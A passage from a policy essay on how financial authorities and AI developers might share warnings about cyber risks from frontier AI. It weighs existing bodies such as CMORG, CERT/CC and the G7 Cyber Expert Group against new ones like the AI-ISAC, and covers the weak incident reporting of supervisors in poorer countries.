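Most of these channels serve rich countries or financial centres. According to Yong, the Financial Stability Board has warned that cyber risks from frontier AI can cross borders through financial connections and differences in countries' laws and cyber capabilities. A weakly defended bank in a poor country can give attackers a way to reach its foreign partners.

The International Monetary Fund has long been concerned about supervision in such countries. In its 2023 survey of 51 emerging and developing economies, more than half of the financial supervisors had no dedicated system for reporting cyber incidents. These supervisors would struggle to contribute to an international exchange, and a technical warning might reach an office with nobody to act on it. Automatic patches, or a short list of urgent repairs with instructions a small team can follow, would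 help these countries more than joining another group.

The Financial Stability Board would be an obvious place to widen the exchange, since its members include Brazil, China and India as well as the G7 countries. But it is unsuitable for sharing details of unpatched flaws, because some members' governments spy on each other. It could still circulate AI model test results, advice on defence and news of patches that are already public.

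### Existing bodies or new ones?

The main arguments for using existing bodies are trust and speed. CMORG held its webinar 37 days after Mythos Preview was announced, while the AI-ISAC has apparently still not opened, more than 16 months after the White House called for it. A webinar is much easier to organise than a membership body with its own rules and funding, so the comparison is a little unfair. But CMORG could start immediately because its members, chairs and meetings were already in place.

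Every new body also adds a decision for the person who finds a flaw. Lorenc expects that "there's going to be some flowchart about who you tell in what order". If there are four hubs to choose from, some reports will go to the wrong one, and each copy of a report is another chance of a leak.

The argument for new bodies is that the old ones leave out important people. Most bank security networks did not include AI developers, whose own forum did not include bank supervisors. Older groups also have few established procedures for handling thousands of reports at once. Hong Kong and Singapore show that an existing authority can start a new group quickly when it already supervises many of the members.

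For software flaws, it seems better to strengthen CERT/CC and connect new tools to it than to build a rival, provided somebody pays for the analysts. For information about what models can do, there is no link between developers, testing institutes and financial supervisors in different countries. The G7 Cyber Expert Group could invite developers and testing institutes to its meetings, which would not require a new body. A new body would be easier to justify if developers refused to share information with the group, or if its members' secrecy rules prevented them from passing warnings to banks.
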